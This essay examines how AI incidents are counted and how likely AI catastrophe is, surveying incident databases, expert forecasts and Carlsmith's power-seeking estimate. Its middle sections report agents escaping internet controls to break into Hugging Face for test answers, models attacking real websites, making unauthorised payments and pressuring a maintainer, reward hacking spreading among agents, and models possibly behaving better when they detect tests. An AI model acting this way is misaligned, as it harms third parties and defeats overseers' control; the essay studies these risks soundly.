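The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

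These counts depend heavily on where people look. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes adding 148 incidents to the database between May and July. After noticing fake videos about an election in Kosovo, he searched the local news and worked backwards. At least 15 of these incidents concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02 per cent of the world's people. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens.

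The OECD's monitor also includes hazards, which need not have hurt anyone. One entry from September 2026 is a warning about AI from China's minister of state security. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth may come from journalists writing more about AI.

If people use AI ten times as much and each use becomes half as dangerous, the number of incidents still rises fivefold. A better measure would divide harm by use, as airlines do when they count deaths per passenger, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

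In an MIT tracker that uses AI to classify the database's entries, the share of incidents people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough fell. Of Atherton's 148 entries, 27 concern scams and 25 concern political influence. The total number of incidents can therefore rise while the share that are accidents falls.

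The severity of an AI incident is hard to judge even when the case is well known. In a test described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a study of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about an incident's cause and extent is unavoidable.

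The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, tracks reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But an AI break-in also became public that month and drew wide coverage, so people may have reported more incidents because they were paying more attention.

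### The deadliest cases

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after faulty sensor readings led an automatic system to push their noses down repeatedly, killing 346 people. The AI Incident Database includes the crashes, although the system used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Every aircraft of the type shared the flaw, and the planes stayed in service for more than four months after the first crash, until regulators grounded them worldwide.

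More people died in Myanmar in 2017, when soldiers attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated at least 6,700 violent deaths in the first month. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had contributed substantially to the violence by promoting hateful posts. If so, they helped cause thousands of deaths that the company did not intend. But the soldiers killed deliberately, and nobody knows how many people would have died without the algorithms.

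Two of the cases Atherton added are also very serious, but in both it is hard to tell how much of the harm AI caused. One is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, which reportedly involved an AI targeting system. The other is the failure of Google's earthquake alert system in Turkey in February 2023, when it underestimated the first of that month's earthquakes. Google later acknowledged that it had sent only 469 of its most urgent warnings, though about ten million people could have received one. The earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, but a warning of up to 35 seconds would have saved only some of them.

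Even the Myanmar toll is about 180,000 times smaller than the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold.

### Agents that attacked real systems in 2026

The databases hardly cover accidents that happen before a company releases a system. Such accidents made up at most a few per cent of the incidents that MIT classified in each year from 2021 to 2025. Yet most of the important AI accidents of 2026 happened during testing.

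The most serious accident began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents running mainly on an unreleased model got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other organisations, to look for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

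OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to begin stopping the tests after its agents first reached the internet on 26 May. One of its teams noticed some of this activity within days, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise its significance, so they repaired the service and testing resumed. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July prompted the company to begin stopping the tests.

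The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Many already had the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found them. Agents also persisted when they should have given up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

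OpenAI locked away the unreleased model, delayed large training runs and expanded its monitoring. More cases then emerged, and by mid-October the company had disclosed 19, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, which OpenAI did not discover until September. The company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters.

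Anthropic's most serious cases began when somebody set up a test wrongly. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic disclosed the first cases on 30 July and notified everyone affected. It then used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for other cases. Anthropic says the search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring, though Claude may overlook the same things when it checks transcripts as when it acts.

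In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder group of cases. Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted forms it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who treated it as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the mistake "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

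The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour much sooner. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July, with internet access on and misuse filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute detected the actions on 28 July and reported them publicly within about ten days. It found no resulting harm.

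Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of further incidents. Most are not known to have harmed anyone, and the total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Companies run at least hundreds of thousands of tests, so a company that doubles its testing may find twice as many incidents even if its models are no worse.

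Outsiders know about many of these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. A company that investigates carefully and publishes its findings can therefore look more dangerous than one that does neither.

### Cheating and neglect in groups of agents

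OpenAI's agents sometimes adopted goals from one another, and experiments published in November 2026 suggest that this was not a fluke. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. He fixed the experimental plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

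Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

If a cheating agent has three honest neighbours and each has a 44 per cent chance of copying it, an average of 1.3 will do so. Because this is more than one, cheating could keep spreading until no honest agents were left. This estimate is rough, since some agents in the experiment may have had several cheating neighbours.

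The 20,000 agents are also less varied than they sound, because all are copies of six models. An agent that copies a trick for passing a task might not copy one that could hurt people.

In a second study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams often acted less safely, largely because each agent checked less and left problems for others. Letting the agents chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish safety rules did. These remedies are simple, though it is unclear how well they would work in long projects or against agents that had already begun to cheat together.

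### What harmless incidents can show about large ones

Small incidents help reveal weaknesses. The 2026 cases are good evidence that agents will sometimes bypass a barrier to finish a task, and that companies can fail to notice for weeks. Both matter because most routes to a planetary-scale accident require harm to grow faster than people respond.

A long run of harmless incidents is much weaker evidence that a disaster will not happen. If none of 20,000 incidents was disastrous, the statistical rule used earlier for rare test failures gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 6,700 incidents leads to disaster. At that upper limit, another 20,000 incidents next year would include about three disasters. The true number could also be zero, and nothing in the record suggests that a typical incident could have killed anyone.

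The harm was small partly because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers. Many organisations download models and data from the company, so agents trying to tamper with those files might have done much wider damage with the same access. On the other hand, OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards and given the agents a hacking task. It could also still shut the agents down once it noticed them, which is the main difference between this incident and an irreversible loss of control.

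Later tests of the same behaviour are hard to interpret. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK institute replayed its July scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often. They may be safer, or they may behave better when a scenario looks like a test.

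### Ord's contrast between nature and technology

Incidents provide little evidence about the largest accidents, so people have turned to expert judgement. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He put the risk from all causes in the coming century at 1 in 6, about 1,700 times as high, and attributed nearly all of it to human activity. The largest single risk he listed was unaligned AI, at 1 in 10.

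The estimate of natural risk is based on our species' long record of survival, while the estimate of human-made risk depends on Ord's judgement about technologies that are new or do not exist yet. The difference between them is therefore not a measured rise in risk.

Ord assumed a roughly even chance that AI would surpass people at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance if AI does surpass people. Harm from unaligned AI counts as an accident here, so his figure is closer than most to an estimate of accident risk. But existential catastrophe is a much higher threshold than planetary-scale harm.

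### Forecasters and AI specialists

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament on such risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 specialists in various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world events. One question was how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, a threshold close to Bostrom's.

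The next year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Only about 15 per cent of those they contacted replied.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate | Does the question separate accident from misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10% | Largely |
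| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% | No |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12% | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | No |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | Partly |

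All of these estimates except Ord's are medians. The last two rows are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the wording seems to have doubled the typical answer, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

The specialists in the tournament may have given higher estimates partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and no AI system has ever killed 10 per cent of humanity. This method works well for elections, but there is no good evidence that it works for new technologies over 80 years. Forecasters also lack the usual incentive for accuracy, because nobody could reward a correct forecast of extinction.

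The participants spent four months trying to persuade one another, and their views barely moved. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with eleven people worried about AI and eleven who were not. After eight weeks, the first group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the second group's was 0.12 per cent. But the two groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

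Both sides of the 2022 tournament underestimated the speed of AI progress. AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. The specialists were less wrong, but when the institute later checked the near-term questions, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much risk they saw. The Olympiad result therefore doesn't prove that the specialists are also right about catastrophe, but it is a good reason to discount any low estimate of risk that depended on slow progress.

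### Newer assessments

The institute has since asked narrower questions. In its 2025 study of AI and biology, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, but fell to 0.4 per cent with strong safeguards as well. These figures combine leaks and attacks, which require different safeguards. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed several hundred specialists repeatedly since 2025, has published mostly on how fast AI will advance and spread. Those forecasts are more useful for estimating when a catastrophe might become possible than how likely it is.

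The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does separate accident from misuse. It treats malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects as different kinds of risk, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Bengio and his colleagues found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and gave no probability. They thought current systems could not yet cause it but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own for longer. They published in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in. That incident fits their account of improving skills, and also their view that such systems were not yet beyond control, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents.

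### Thorstad's case against high estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many published estimates of existential risk are far too high. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that these estimates tend to shrink when somebody studies the details. Ord, for example, gave climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. John Halstead later examined the possible mechanisms at length and arrived at roughly 1 in 100,000.

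For AI, Thorstad examined *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the danger into six steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He estimates a 65 per cent chance that capable planning systems will be feasible by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that people will have strong incentives to build them. He puts the chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive at 40 per cent. The last three steps are that some dangerous systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent), that they go on to disempower humanity (40 per cent), and that this is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplying the six estimates gives an overall chance of about 5 per cent.

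Carlsmith's estimate is almost entirely about accidents, because nobody in his scenario wants the systems to take over. The first four steps of his estimate give a 13.5 per cent chance of an accident costing over a trillion dollars, which is serious but far short of Bostrom's threshold.

Thorstad objects mainly to the claim that such systems would seek power. Power would be useful for many goals, but he thinks Carlsmith offers too little argument that a system would therefore try to take it from all of humanity. Small disagreements like this compound, and halving just the third, fourth and fifth numbers lowers the final estimate to 0.6 per cent, not far from the superforecasters' estimate for extinction.

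But estimates can also rise on closer study, as Carlsmith's did in 2022, when he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Thorstad has also argued, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an explosive rate, because good ideas become harder to find and some part of the process always slows the rest. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against this, although a doubling is far from explosive. The estimate does not affect his objection about power, which depends on what goals AI systems will have, not on how quickly they improve.
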